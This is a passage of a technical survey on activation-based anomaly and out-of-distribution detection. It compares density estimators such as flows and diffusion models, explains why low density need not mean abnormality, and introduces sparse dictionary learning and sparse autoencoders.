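reach(a, b) = max(‖a − b‖, r_k(b)),

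and a local density ρ(a), which is 1 divided by the average reach from a to its k nearest neighbors. The score is the average of ρ(b)/ρ(z) over the k nearest neighbors b of z. A new point 1 unit away from a cluster whose points are about 0.1 apart scores about 10, while a point 1 unit away from neighbors that are themselves 1 unit apart scores about 1. The detector stores r_k and ρ for every reference activation along with the activation itself.

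In the one comparison by Sun and colleagues, this correction made detection worse. With CIFAR-10 as normal data, the local outlier factor had an average AUROC of 93.5% and an FPR95 of 40.1%, compared with 97.9% and 11.1% for the plain neighbor distance. One possible reason is that abnormal activations often lie near sparse regions, where the local outlier factor treats large distances between neighbors as normal.

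### Normalizing flows

A normalizing flow is an invertible neural network f, trained so that f(z) follows a standard Gaussian q when z is a normal activation. The density of z follows from the change-of-variables formula,

p(z) = q(f(z)) · |det ∂f(z)/∂z|.

The determinant measures how much f expands or shrinks volume around z. For example, if f(z) = z/2 in one dimension, the determinant is 0.5. At z = 2, the standard Gaussian density of f(z) = 1 is 0.242, so the density of z is 0.242 × 0.5 = 0.121. A Gaussian with variance 4 has this same density at z = 2, because halving such a variable gives one with variance 1.

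The Gaussian detector is a special case of a flow-based detector, with f(z) = Σ^(−1/2)(z − μ). The squared length of f(z) is then the squared Mahalanobis distance. A more general flow replaces this single linear step with many nonlinear ones.

Computing the determinant is slow for a general network with hundreds of inputs. Many flows avoid this by splitting the coordinates into two groups in each layer. The layer leaves the first group unchanged, then scales and shifts each coordinate in the second group by amounts that ordinary neural networks compute from the first. The determinant is then the product of the scales, and the layer is easy to invert. The next layer splits the coordinates differently. Training maximizes the average log density of the reference activations. Afterwards, the detector stores only the weights of f, and scoring an input takes one pass through f.

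Cook, Lavoie and Waslander (2024), in *Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows*, fitted flows to unit-length activations from ImageNet classifiers. On a ResNet-50, the flow had an AUROC of 98.2% on close-ups of textures, compared with 80.5% for the highest class probability. But it did worse than the highest class probability on the other three OOD collections, for example 81.8% against 88.4% on plants from iNaturalist. These scores look similar to those of the neighbour distance, with which Sun and colleagues got 97.4% on textures and 85.9% on the plants. They used the same four collections and a separately trained ResNet-50, and did not train a density model.

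Training a flow for longer often made it a worse detector. With CIFAR-10 as normal data and house numbers as OOD images, the AUROC was 96.1% after the first pass through the training data and 84.4% after a thousand passes. Ordinary overfitting doesn't fully explain this, because the AUROC began to fall long before the flow's fit to held-out normal images got worse. The density that the flow assigned to the house numbers also rose during training. Cook and colleagues therefore stopped training after one pass in all their experiments. They also found that residual flows, which estimate densities better than the two other designs they tried, were no better at detection.

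The flow's results depended heavily on the network that produced the activations. Across 80 ImageNet classifiers, its AUROC on textures tended to be higher when each class clustered more tightly (r = 0.72) and lower when the activations spread over more of the sphere (r = −0.68). These correlations fit the argument that density estimation works when activations fill only a small part of their space, although they don't measure how many dimensions the activations fill.

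### Diffusion models

Diffusion models also define an invertible map to a Gaussian, but without special layers that make the determinant easy to compute. During training, the procedure adds random noise ε to a reference activation,

z_t = α_t z + σ_t ε,

where t runs from 0 (almost no noise) to 1 (almost pure noise). A network ε̂ receives z_t and t and learns to predict ε by minimizing the squared error ‖ε − ε̂(z_t, t)‖².

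Noisy activations tend to lie outside the dense regions they came from, so subtracting the predicted noise moves a point toward higher density. For a perfectly trained network, −ε̂(z_t, t)/σ_t equals the gradient of log p_t at z_t, where p_t is the density of the noisy activations.

Getting from this gradient to the density itself takes three steps:

1. Use the gradient to define a velocity v(z, t) that smoothly carries the distribution of normal activations to a Gaussian as t goes from 0 to 1.
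2. Start at the new activation z(0), follow the velocity numerically to z(1), and compute the Gaussian density there.
3. Add up the expansion or contraction of volume along the path:

log p₀(z(0)) = log p₁(z(1)) + ∫₀¹ ∇·v(z(t), t) dt.

The integral serves the same purpose as the determinant in a normalizing flow. Its integrand, the divergence ∇·v, would take a lot of computation to evaluate exactly, so implementations estimate it with random vectors. The detector stores the network's weights, and each input requires many passes through the network. Järve and colleagues used 50 integration steps.

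Some detectors use a denoising error as the score. A large error suggests that an input is unusual, but unlike the integral, it doesn't give a density. *Diffuse to Detect* (2026), which screens electronic chips, averages the noise-prediction error over several intermediate noise levels. *PsyDrift* (2026) trains its model on the activations of people without autism, then adds noise to a new person's activation, removes it, and measures how far the result is from the original. *Beyond Penalization* (2026) needs only one denoising step, and its score matched or beat five earlier detectors on three anomaly benchmarks.

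### Do diffusion likelihoods beat simpler scores?

Two groups tested diffusion likelihoods on activations in 2025. In *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025) compared detectors on six classifiers, using ImageNet as normal data. They also trained a version that estimates the density given the classifier's predicted class. The table shows the average AUROC (%) over four OOD collections.

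| Network | Mahalanobis distance | k-th neighbor | Diffusion | Diffusion, given class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 96.0 | 92.5 | 95.2 | 96.4 |
| Swin | 92.2 | 92.2 | 91.6 | 92.0 |
| DeiT | 85.0 | 85.5 | 82.9 | 83.8 |
| RepVGG | 86.1 | 87.8 | 82.0 | 83.4 |
| ResNet-50d | 88.3 | 89.7 | 83.2 | 84.1 |
| BiT | 86.6 | 85.2 | 81.7 | 82.8 |

The class-conditional diffusion model was the best of the four on ViT, by less than half a point. On the other five networks, both diffusion models did worse than the Mahalanobis distance and the neighbor distance. Ding and colleagues suggest that the three convolutional networks at the bottom may need a larger diffusion model because their activations have at least 2,048 coordinates.

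The choice of network mattered more than the choice of estimator. ViT and DeiT have the same architecture and differ in their training, but every detector in the table scored 7 to 13 points lower on DeiT. The ranking of two detectors can also reverse between networks with the same architecture. On the plant photographs, the ViT in this test had an FPR95 of 2.1% with the Mahalanobis distance and 35.7% with the neighbor distance. Sun and colleagues had tested a network with the same architecture and found 17.6% with the Mahalanobis distance and 7.3% with the neighbor distance.

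Averaged over the six networks, the neighbour distance scored 0.2 points below the Mahalanobis distance, and the class-conditional diffusion model scored 2.0 points below it. On this evidence, a more flexible density model doesn't generally improve on a Gaussian. It can help when the Gaussian fails badly, as the plain Mahalanobis distance did on the ResNet-50 of Sun and colleagues, but rescaling the features to unit length is simpler and worth trying first.

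Flexibility is more useful when there are no labels, since the class-conditional Gaussian can't be fitted without them. On ViT, the diffusion model without labels was well ahead of the neighbour distance. It had no such advantage on three networks trained without labels. The two methods were within 0.2 points of each other on two of them, and the neighbour distance was 2.8 points ahead on the third. When Ding and colleagues treated healthy tissue as normal and tumours as abnormal, the diffusion model was one point ahead on one pathology network and almost four behind on another.

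Järve and colleagues trained their diffusion models on the 512-dimensional activations of ResNet-18 classifiers. Each cell below gives the AUROC (%) on near-OOD images, then on far-OOD images.

| Normal data | Relative Mahalanobis | k-th neighbor | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.8 / 92.2 | 90.6 / 93.0 | 87.3 / 91.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.2 / 82.9 | 80.2 / 82.4 | 76.2 / 79.4 |
| ImageNet-200 | 82.6 / 88.1 | 81.6 / 93.2 | 52.2 / 63.8 |

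In both studies, a diffusion likelihood can detect OOD images when the model is trained on activations, even though likelihoods on raw pixels often fail, but it usually does no better than simpler scores. The results differ on larger datasets. On ImageNet-200, Järve and colleagues' diffusion likelihood was barely better than chance at detecting near-OOD images, and even a single Gaussian without covariances did better (70.9%). They suspect their model was too small or undertrained for 200 classes. This is plausible, because Ding and colleagues got useful results with all 1,000 classes, although on different networks.

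The integral term in the likelihood may even make detection worse. Järve and colleagues dropped it and scored each input using only the Gaussian density at the end of the path, which is not a probability density over inputs. Near-OOD AUROC rose from 87.3% to 89.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 52.2% to 59.1% on ImageNet-200, but fell slightly on CIFAR-100.

Another of their scores reached 80.9% on near-OOD images for ImageNet-200. It computes the noise-prediction error separately for each of the classifier's five most likely classes and measures how clearly one class has the smallest error. This is closer to a test of the classifier's confidence than to a density estimate, so its success provides little evidence about likelihoods.

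It is also unclear whether a better density estimate makes a better detector. Ding and colleagues trained diffusion models with different depths, learning rates and training times on the activations of one network. The models that fitted held-out normal images better also detected OOD images better. Cook and colleagues found the opposite for flows. The two experiments used different estimators, networks and OOD images, and any of these differences could explain the conflict. Until someone tests them separately, a good fit to normal data is not a safe guide for choosing a detector.

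### A diffusion model of language-model activations

A much larger reference set is available for language models, because every token of text yields an activation. In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained diffusion models on one billion activations from a middle layer of Llama models run on web text. For the one-billion-parameter Llama, whose activations have 2,048 coordinates, their largest diffusion model had 3.3 billion parameters, about three times as many as the Llama model itself.

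Luo and colleagues first checked whether the diffusion models could generate realistic activations. The Fréchet distance between 50,000 generated activations and 50,000 real ones was 0.53, close to the 0.22 between two sets of real ones. But this measure compares only means and covariances, so samples from a Gaussian with the right mean and covariance would also do well. In a more demanding test, they mixed activations from the eight-billion-parameter Llama with noise, used the diffusion model to remove the noise, and put the results back into Llama. Llama's prediction loss rose by 0.05, compared with 0.20 when they used activations rebuilt by a sparse autoencoder, a small network that approximates each activation with a few learned directions.

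The researchers also tested the diffusion model on steering, which adds a vector to a language model's activations to change its output, for example to make it more positive. Strong steering often makes the text incoherent. Cleaning up the steered activations with the diffusion model made the text more fluent for the same strength of effect. To test interpretation, the researchers tried to predict 113 properties of a text, such as whether it concerned baseball, from a single unit inside the diffusion model. For the larger Llama, the average AUROC was 87%, against 76% for a single unit of a sparse autoencoder.

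None of these experiments tested anomaly detection. Luo and colleagues mention it only as a future direction, suggesting that a high denoising loss might flag unusual activations.

Their results bear on the sample-size problem. The gap between the training loss and its estimated minimum halved with each 60-fold increase in computing power, whereas the kernel formula for 2,048 dimensions requires 2⁵¹³ times as much data to halve the error. A denoising loss isn't the error of a density estimate, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. But steady improvement from such modest increases in computing power suggests that activations have a structure that a neural network can learn but a kernel estimate can't exploit. A detector built on this model would still miss an unusual sequence of activations that are ordinary one by one, because it treats each token's activation separately.

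## Why low density is not the same as abnormality

A density-based detector works only if abnormal inputs fall where normal ones are sparse. This condition often fails for models of image pixels. Glow, a normalizing flow, gave house numbers a higher density than the CIFAR-10 photographs it was trained on, and Nalisnick and colleagues found the same reversal with other datasets. A Glow trained on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small gray pictures of clothing, averaged 2.96 bits per dimension on new clothing pictures but only 1.83 on handwritten digits, where fewer bits mean higher density. Glows trained on celebrity faces or on ImageNet also assigned house numbers a higher density than images from their own datasets. The reversal isn't symmetric, since a Glow trained on house numbers gives CIFAR-10 photographs a lower density than house numbers.

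New CIFAR-10 photographs took about 1.07 more bits per dimension to encode than images of house numbers. Each image has 3,072 dimensions, so a typical house number had a density about 2³³⁰⁰ times as high as a typical photograph's. House numbers had the higher density throughout training, and averaging five separately trained models made almost no difference.

Nalisnick and colleagues attributed much of the higher density of house numbers to their lower variance. House numbers and CIFAR-10 photographs have roughly the same mean image, but house numbers vary less in all three color channels. The log density curves downward around that mean, so images closer to it get a higher density. Moving either dataset's pixels toward middle gray raised its density, and images of a single constant color had the highest density of all, at 0.59 bits per dimension.

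### The typical set

Even a perfect density model can have its highest values where data almost never occur. Take a standard Gaussian with 1,000 coordinates. At distance r from the origin,

log p = −r²/2 − 919,

so the density is highest at the origin. But r² is the sum of 1,000 squared coordinates that average 1 each. It is therefore close to 1,000 for nearly every sample, with a standard deviation of about 45. Samples lie at a radius of about 31.6, give or take 0.7, and their log density is about 500 nats lower than at the origin (one nat is a factor of e). The chance that a sample falls within 25 of the origin is below 10⁻²⁰, because there is so little volume near the center.

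The typical set consists of the points whose log density is close to its average over the distribution. The origin is far outside this set, but a detector that flags only low densities accepts it. The Mahalanobis distance has the same problem. An activation exactly at the mean gets the best possible score of 0, although normal activations with d coordinates have a squared distance D² of about d. This may partly explain why the detector missed the short activations that Müller and Hein reported.

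Nalisnick and three colleagues proposed a remedy in 2019, the typicality test. It flags inputs whose log density is too far from the average in either direction:

|log p(x) + H| > ε,

where −H is the average log density and ε is the tolerance. This would flag the origin, and it could flag house numbers for having too high a density. The original test averages log p over a batch of inputs, which makes small shifts easier to see. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, object that real inputs rarely come in batches that are entirely normal or entirely abnormal. The test also misses abnormal inputs whose densities happen to match the normal ones.

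Li and colleagues add that whether a point is typical depends on which property one measures. In the 1,000-dimensional Gaussian, the point whose coordinates are all 1 has a radius of exactly √1000, so it passes the typicality test. But the average of a sample's coordinates has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of only 0.032, so this point's average of 1 is more than 30 standard deviations too high. The origin's average is exactly 0, so it looks typical by that measure. Checking both the radius and the average would catch both points but leave other properties unchecked.

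### A wrong density or a misleading one?

If house numbers are like the origin of the Gaussian, the true density of CIFAR-10 photographs is high at house numbers, and a better model would not help. Lily Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath disputed this in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2021). They assumed that the two kinds of image don't overlap, in which case the true density of CIFAR-10 at a house number is zero and any high value is a model error.

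Such an error can have almost no effect on the usual measure of fit. Suppose a model mixes Glow's CIFAR-10 density, weighted 99%, with a house-number density, weighted 1%. Compared with Glow alone, the mixture loses at most 0.015 bits per image on CIFAR-10 photographs, or 0.000005 bits per dimension. The Glow that Nalisnick and colleagues trained on house numbers reached 2.06 bits per dimension on them, and weighting that density at 1% adds only 0.002. The mixture would therefore still assign house numbers a much higher density than CIFAR-10 photographs, which take 3.46 bits per dimension.

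Even slight Gaussian noise on the photographs makes their density positive everywhere, so Le Lan and Dinh reject the assumption that the datasets don't overlap. But a positive density can still be tiny. A little noise has a negligible chance of turning a photograph of a horse into a house number, so model error remains the more plausible explanation for this pair of datasets.

Kirichenko and colleagues showed experimentally that the error arises because the flows they studied give an image a high density when each layer can accurately predict some of the image's pixels from the others. Neighboring pixels usually have similar colors, so a flow trained only on clothing can predict the pixels of a handwritten digit, especially those in the plain background.

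When each layer had to predict one half of the image from the other, the flow got around the restriction. Its first layer stored information about the top half in the bottom half, and the next layer used it. Narrowing the networks inside the layers to as few as 10 units made this harder. The flow trained on clothing then gave digits a lower density than clothing, but a similar flow trained on faces still gave house numbers a slightly higher density than faces.

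The flows could tell the datasets apart when training explicitly lowered the density they assigned to the second dataset, so they weren't too weak to do it. Ordinary training only maximizes density on the training images, and Kirichenko and colleagues proved that this leaves the density of other images almost unconstrained. For any bounded density model and any finite set of foreign images, there is another model with the same density on every training image and an arbitrarily high density on the foreign ones. Which of these solutions training finds depends on the model's design.

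### Densities change with the coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh's objection would apply even to a model without any error. Let x follow a standard Gaussian in one dimension. The density is 0.399 at 0 and 0.00013 at 4, so 4 looks about 3,000 times less normal. Now record u = Φ(x) instead, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function, the probability that a sample is at most x. The point 0 becomes 0.5 and the point 4 becomes 0.99997. By the change-of-variables formula, the new density is

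p(x) / Φ′(x) = p(x) / p(x) = 1

for every point. Neither a density threshold nor a typicality test can now rank 0 and 4, although u contains the same information as x.

Other changes of coordinates can reverse the ranking. A function with slope p(x)/s(x) gives each point the new density s(x), and s can be almost any positive function. In two or more dimensions, a change of coordinates can even swap the densities of a normal and an abnormal point without changing the distribution. So if activations follow a standard Gaussian in some set of coordinates, the low-density ones aren't necessarily abnormal.

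These functions are contrived, and many ordinary changes are harmless. An invertible linear map, for example, multiplies every density by the same constant, so it preserves their ranking. But cameras and image software apply nonlinear changes for reasons unrelated to anomaly detection. Le Lan and Dinh also built an example with plain pixel values. Nearly all of its pixels are shades of black, and about one in a thousand is white. The black shades occupy a thousand times as much color space as the white ones, so black and white have the same density. A density-based detector would miss the white pixels and flag a few dark gray ones that a viewer can hardly distinguish from black.

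Järve and colleagues identified a condition under which density gives the best possible ranking. By a classical result in statistics, the Neyman-Pearson lemma, the optimal score is the ratio

p_OOD(x) / p_ID(x).

If abnormal inputs are spread evenly over the space, the numerator of the likelihood ratio (their density) is constant, and ranking by low density is optimal. But inputs that are evenly spread in one set of coordinates may not be in another, so choosing coordinates means guessing where abnormal inputs will fall. For example, suppose u = Φ(x), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of x for normal inputs. Normal inputs are evenly spread in u, so if abnormal inputs were too, no score could separate them.

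### Dividing by a background density

A likelihood-ratio detector divides the density of normal inputs by a background density, which is an explicit guess at the density of abnormal inputs, and flags inputs for which the ratio is low. A change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor, which cancels. Le Lan and Dinh's argument therefore doesn't apply to the ratio, but the background density is hard to choose.

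Ren and colleagues introduced such a ratio for generative models in 2019, before Ren proposed the relative Mahalanobis distance. They argued that the statistics of an image's background dominate its density, and used a second model to cancel them. Serrà and colleagues corrected the density for the image's complexity, measured by its compressed size. This correction is also a ratio, with the compressor as the background model, because a compressor that stores an image in L bits implicitly assigns it a probability of about 2⁻ᴸ.

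*Out-of-distribution Detection via Frequency-regularized Generative Models* (2022) compares these corrections on a variational autoencoder, which estimates a lower bound on the density. The normal data were Fashion-MNIST, and each cell gives the AUROC (%).

| OOD images | Plain density | Likelihood ratio | Complexity correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 16.5 | 86.4 | 93.2 |
| Japanese characters | 63.0 | 96.7 | 62.9 |
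| House numbers | 99.8 | 54.6 | 99.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 100.0 | 92.9 | 90.5 |
| Indoor and outdoor scenes | 100.0 | 99.1 | 50.8 |
| Random noise | 100.0 | 100.0 | 49.0 |

Both corrections fix the failure on handwritten digits but cause new failures. The likelihood ratio is little better than chance at detecting house numbers, which the plain density detects almost perfectly. The complexity correction fails on noise, perhaps because both the generative model and the compressor handle noise poorly. Choi, Yoon and colleagues (*Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models*, 2021) likewise found that methods trained on perturbed copies of normal inputs fail on some out-of-distribution datasets. For activations, subtracting a background distance led to a similar trade-off.

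No background can work for every kind of abnormal input. Lily Zhang and her colleagues proved that no test is guaranteed to beat chance when abnormal inputs may come from any distribution. For example, a detector that accepts 95% of normal inputs will catch no abnormal inputs if they all fall in the region it accepts. Any claim that a detector works therefore depends on an assumption about which abnormal inputs will occur.

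### Modeling activations instead of pixels

Another response is to estimate density in a different space. Ding and colleagues trained a diffusion model on CIFAR-10 pixels and found that it also gave house numbers a higher density than CIFAR-10 images. The reversal disappeared when they trained the diffusion model on the last activations of a ResNet-18 that classified CIFAR-10. In a similar experiment, Järve and colleagues obtained an AUROC of 93.3% on house numbers.

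Lower dimension alone doesn't explain the improvement. Kirichenko and colleagues trained flows on activations with 1,792 coordinates, more than half the number of pixel values in the images. With celebrity faces or house numbers as the normal data, the AUROC was close to 100% on both foreign datasets. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data, it was a modest 73% on house numbers, but the ranking was no longer reversed. The activations came from a classifier trained on ImageNet, so they probably reflected the content of an image more than its texture or brightness.

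How well a density model detects abnormal inputs depends heavily on the network. Ding and colleagues tested three vision transformers trained without labels, using ImageNet as normal data and plant photographs from iNaturalist as out-of-distribution data. The same kind of diffusion model had an AUROC of 99.3% on DINOv2's activations, 86.7% on DINO's, and 41.4% on MAE's.

### New classes with familiar features

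A classifier may map a new kind of input onto the activations of a class it was trained on. Researchers call this feature collapse. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on only the airplanes, cats and trucks of CIFAR-10, and it classified 95% of new images from these classes correctly. When they tested it on dogs, the activations overlapped almost entirely with those of cats, and the Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of only 53.7%. To recognize cats, the network needed only features that separate them from vehicles, and dogs have most of those features too.

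To measure the overlap in larger networks, they trained a linear classifier on the activations of normal and OOD images. Real detectors don't have access to such OOD examples, so they treated the classifier's performance as an upper limit for any detector. The normal images came from ImageNet and the OOD images from ImageNet-OOD, which was chosen to exclude ImageNet's 1,000 categories. Even for the largest version of DINOv2, which was trained on internet-scale data, the AUROC was below 95%. This isn't a strict limit, because a nonlinear classifier might separate the images better. But it shows that some new classes are hard to separate from normal images even when the classifier is trained on examples of both.

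They attribute a second part of the error to directions that don't help detection. For four ImageNet classifiers, they computed the directions of greatest variance in the combined normal and OOD activations, and kept the number of directions that gave the best result. This raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average. On the two vision transformers, it closed almost all of the gap between the Mahalanobis distance and the linear classifier. But the useful directions differed between OOD collections, so someone who has only normal inputs can't know which ones to keep. On a small vision transformer, for example, the 32 directions that helped most with ImageNet-OOD made detection worse for textures and plants.

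Scores based on the classifier's confidence miss abnormal inputs that the classifier confidently assigns to a known class. Li and colleagues trained a small network to distinguish cars from trucks, and it labeled dogs as trucks with the same confidence as real trucks. Classifiers can also be uncertain about normal inputs. Confidence was so low on ImageNet photographs showing several categories that the AUROC for separating them from ImageNet-OOD was only about 60%.

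Some of their other evidence is weaker. Confidence scores failed almost completely on the "striped" images of the Textures collection, but Bitterwolf and colleagues had found zebras, an ImageNet class, in that category. In a test on text, a language model judged whether one sentence follows from another. Confidence scores failed to flag at least 95% of the sentence pairs from a second dataset of image captions, but that dataset poses the same task, so the model may have had good reason to be confident.

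Li and colleagues conclude that all these detectors measure the wrong quantity. The aim is to find the probability that an input came from another distribution, which density, distance and confidence don't give. In their example, normal inputs come from a Gaussian with mean 0 and abnormal ones from a Gaussian with mean 2, both with variance 1. The perfect density model of the normal inputs has an AUROC of 85.5%. A badly wrong model, whose mean is far below 0, reaches 92.1% because it ranks larger numbers as more abnormal. If the abnormal inputs had a mean of −2 instead, the perfect model would still get 85.5%, but the wrong one would drop to 7.9%. The example therefore also supports using the density when nothing is known about the abnormal inputs, because it treats both sides of the mean equally.

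They found a similar conflict in real activations. Gradually replacing the Gaussian detector's covariance with the identity matrix made the model fit ImageNet activations from a ResNet-50 worse but detect ImageNet-OOD better. This agrees with Cook and colleagues' results on flows and conflicts with Ding and colleagues' results on diffusion models. But the Gaussian detector works badly on many ResNet-50s, so a change that improves it on them may not help elsewhere.

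Density also depends on how finely a model divides the normal inputs. Suppose half the normal photographs show dogs of 1,000 equally common breeds and half show cats of 10 equally common breeds. A model that learns the frequency of each breed gives each dog breed a probability of 1 in 2,000 and each cat breed 1 in 20, so every dog looks 100 times less normal than every cat. A detector meant to flag other animals should ignore breeds, but the data alone don't determine which distinctions matter.

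The most direct remedy is to train the classifier with an extra class for everything else. Li and colleagues tried this with a network that distinguished keyboards from porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network classified bottles and cans as abnormal, but not hamsters or mice, which are more like porcupines than cups.

Broader training reduces feature collapse but doesn't eliminate it, as the DINOv2 result shows. Some detectors instead use classifiers trained with spectral normalization, which limits how strongly each layer can amplify differences between its inputs. Järve and colleagues caution that when such a detector improves, the improvement may come from the activations rather than the density estimate. Spectral normalization also has to be applied during training, so it can't help with a network that is already trained.

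### What normal inputs alone can teach

Learnability theory studies when normal examples are enough, in principle, to detect abnormal inputs. If normal and abnormal inputs can overlap, no detector can be perfect in general. A gap of fixed width between them makes detection learnable, but merely ruling out overlap does not. Garov and Chaudhuri's algorithm for the case with a gap accepts an input only if no situation consistent with the reference set would make that input abnormal. If the gap has width τ, the algorithm accepts inputs within τ of some reference input, so it is a nearest-neighbor detector with a threshold of τ.

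With enough reference inputs, the method's error becomes as small as desired. The number needed can depend on the unknown distribution, but if the normal inputs lie in a region of known maximum size, the same number is enough whatever the distribution. This number can still grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, because the reference inputs have to cover the region.

Detection is also learnable without a gap between normal and abnormal inputs, provided that the two sets don't overlap and either distribution has a smooth density with a known limit on how abruptly it can change. Near the edge of the normal region, a smooth density has to fall toward zero, so only a few normal inputs can lie close to the abnormal ones. In two or more dimensions, it is not enough to assume only that the normal region is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points.

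These guarantees apply to the space where the detector works. Photographs of cats and dogs may be well separated as images, but the three-class network placed them in the same region of its activation space. Adding more cats to the reference set would describe that region more precisely, but the dogs would still be inside it.

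## How a sparse dictionary of activations is learned

Instead of estimating a density, a dictionary approximates an activation z as

z ≈ b + c₁w₁ + c₂w₂ + … + c_p w_p,

where b is a fixed offset, the atoms w₁ to w_p are directions of length 1, and nearly all of the weights c are zero. These weights form the sparse code. The dictionary is usually overcomplete, meaning that it has more atoms than the activation has coordinates.

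For example, a two-dimensional dictionary might have three atoms, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), with no offset, and rebuild each activation from a single atom with a non-negative weight. It rebuilds the activation (1.2, 1.6) perfectly, as twice the third atom. The closest it can get to (1, −1) is (1, 0), the first atom with a weight of 1, which leaves an error of length 1 because no atom points downward. A detector that scores inputs by this error would flag (1, −1), even though it lies closer to the origin than (1.2, 1.6). If the code could use two atoms and negative weights, the dictionary would rebuild every point in the plane perfectly, so the error would always be zero and the detector could not tell abnormal inputs from normal ones.

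Learning a dictionary means choosing the atoms and the codes together. The usual objective, leaving out the offset, is to minimize

‖z − Wc‖² + λ‖c‖₁,

averaged over the reference activations. W is the matrix whose columns are the atoms, and ‖c‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights, known as the L1 norm. The first term measures reconstruction error and the second penalizes codes that aren't sparse, with λ setting the balance. As Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, set out, the atoms also need a limit on their length. Without one, doubling every atom and halving every weight would lower the penalty and leave the reconstruction unchanged.

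### The superposition hypothesis

The main reason to expect sparse codes to fit activations is the superposition hypothesis, which says that a network represents more features than its activations have dimensions. A feature is a property of the input, such as the language of a text, that corresponds to a direction in activation space. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained very small networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were usually active together, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four as two pairs of opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

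Features that share dimensions interfere with each other. Neighboring directions in a pentagon are 72° apart, so a feature with a value of 1 adds about 0.31 to the value read for each of its neighbors. If features rarely occur together, the network can subtract a small threshold and set negative results to zero. Interference is a smaller problem in high dimensions because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

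Recovering the features from such an activation is possible in principle because so few are active. Barin-Pacela and colleagues estimate that with a million features, 100 of them active at a time, a nonlinear method needs about 920 dimensions to recover them and a linear method needs about 20,000. A typical language model has 4,096 dimensions, which would be enough for the nonlinear method but not the linear one.

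Whether large networks work this way is uncertain. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues learned dictionaries for a small language model and took no position on whether features are real components of a network or a convenient description. They also learned a dictionary for a language model with random weights, and many of its atoms still responded to a single token each. Some of the structure a dictionary finds may therefore come from the text and not from anything the network learned, so a good fit doesn't prove superposition. A detector can work whether or not networks use superposition, provided that normal activations lie close to sums of a few atoms and abnormal ones don't.

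### Finding the codes

Learning the atoms from data goes back to Olshausen and Field's *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996). They wanted to explain why cells in the visual cortex respond to short edges at particular angles. Their algorithm learned 192 atoms from small patches of nature photographs. Most were localized, oriented patterns much like those the cells respond to. For comparison, they computed the directions of greatest variance and got patterns that spread across the whole patch. They argued that such directions suit data shaped like a Gaussian cloud but can't capture lines and edges.

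The algorithm alternates between two steps. It first keeps the atoms fixed and finds a code for each image, then keeps the codes fixed and adjusts the atoms to reduce the error. Later algorithms mostly keep this scheme and improve one or both steps.

Finding the best code is difficult even when the atoms are known. The problem is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every large case quickly. Matching pursuit finds an approximate code by choosing one atom at a time:

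1. Start with the whole activation as the residual.
2. Choose the atom with the largest inner product with the residual, and use that inner product as its weight.
3. Subtract the weighted atom from the residual.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the code has the desired number of atoms.

For the activation (1, 2) and the three atoms above, matching pursuit first chooses (0.6, 0.8) with a weight of 2.2, which leaves a remainder of (−0.32, 0.24). With non-negative weights, it then chooses (0, 1) with a weight of 0.24, which leaves an error of 0.32. But the same two atoms can rebuild (1, 2) exactly, with weights of 5/3 and 2/3. Orthogonal matching pursuit finds this solution because it recalculates all the weights each time it adds an atom.

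Another approach is to minimize the L1 objective directly. The iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm (ISTA) starts with all weights at zero and repeats the update

c ← T(c − 2tWᵀ(Wc − z)),

where t is a small step size. The expression inside the parentheses moves the weights in the direction that reduces the reconstruction error fastest. The function T then moves every weight toward zero by λt and sets any weight smaller than that to exactly zero. If λt is 0.1, for example, a weight of 0.5 becomes 0.4 and a weight of 0.05 becomes 0.

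Beck and Teboulle (2009), in *A Fast Iterative Shrinkage-Thresholding Algorithm for Linear Inverse Problems*, introduced FISTA, a faster version of ISTA that applies the same update at a point extrapolated from the last two estimates. They proved that after m steps, the gap between the objective and its minimum is at most proportional to 1/m for ISTA and 1/m² for FISTA. Making the guaranteed gap 100 times smaller takes 100 times as many steps with ISTA, but only 10 times as many with FISTA.

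### Updating the atoms

Olshausen and Field adjusted all the atoms by a small amount after every 100 images. Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein (2006), in *K-SVD*, replaced each atom with the best one available, given all the others:

1. Pick an atom and collect the training examples whose codes use it.
2. Subtract the contributions of all other atoms from these examples.
3. Find the one direction that best fits what is left, using a singular value decomposition (the SVD in the name).
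4. Make this direction the new atom, update its weights in the same examples, and go on to the next atom.

Step 1 leaves out examples that don't use the atom because the decomposition would otherwise give almost all of them a non-zero weight, and the codes would no longer be sparse. K-SVD generalizes K-means, a standard clustering algorithm. If each code may use only one atom, with a weight of 1, K-SVD becomes K-means and the atoms are the cluster centers.

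The algorithm isn't guaranteed to converge. Updating an atom never increases the total error, but the coding step can increase it because matching pursuit only approximates the best code. The algorithm can also get stuck in a poor solution in which some atoms are hardly used. Aharon and colleagues therefore replaced such atoms, as well as one atom of any nearly identical pair, with the training example that the dictionary reconstructed worst.

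### Sparse autoencoders

Running a separate search for every activation becomes slow with billions of them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) replaces the search with a small neural network, the encoder, which computes an approximate code in one pass. In the version that Bricken and colleagues trained, the encoder and the decoder are

c = ReLU(W_enc(z − b) + b_enc),
ẑ = Wc + b,

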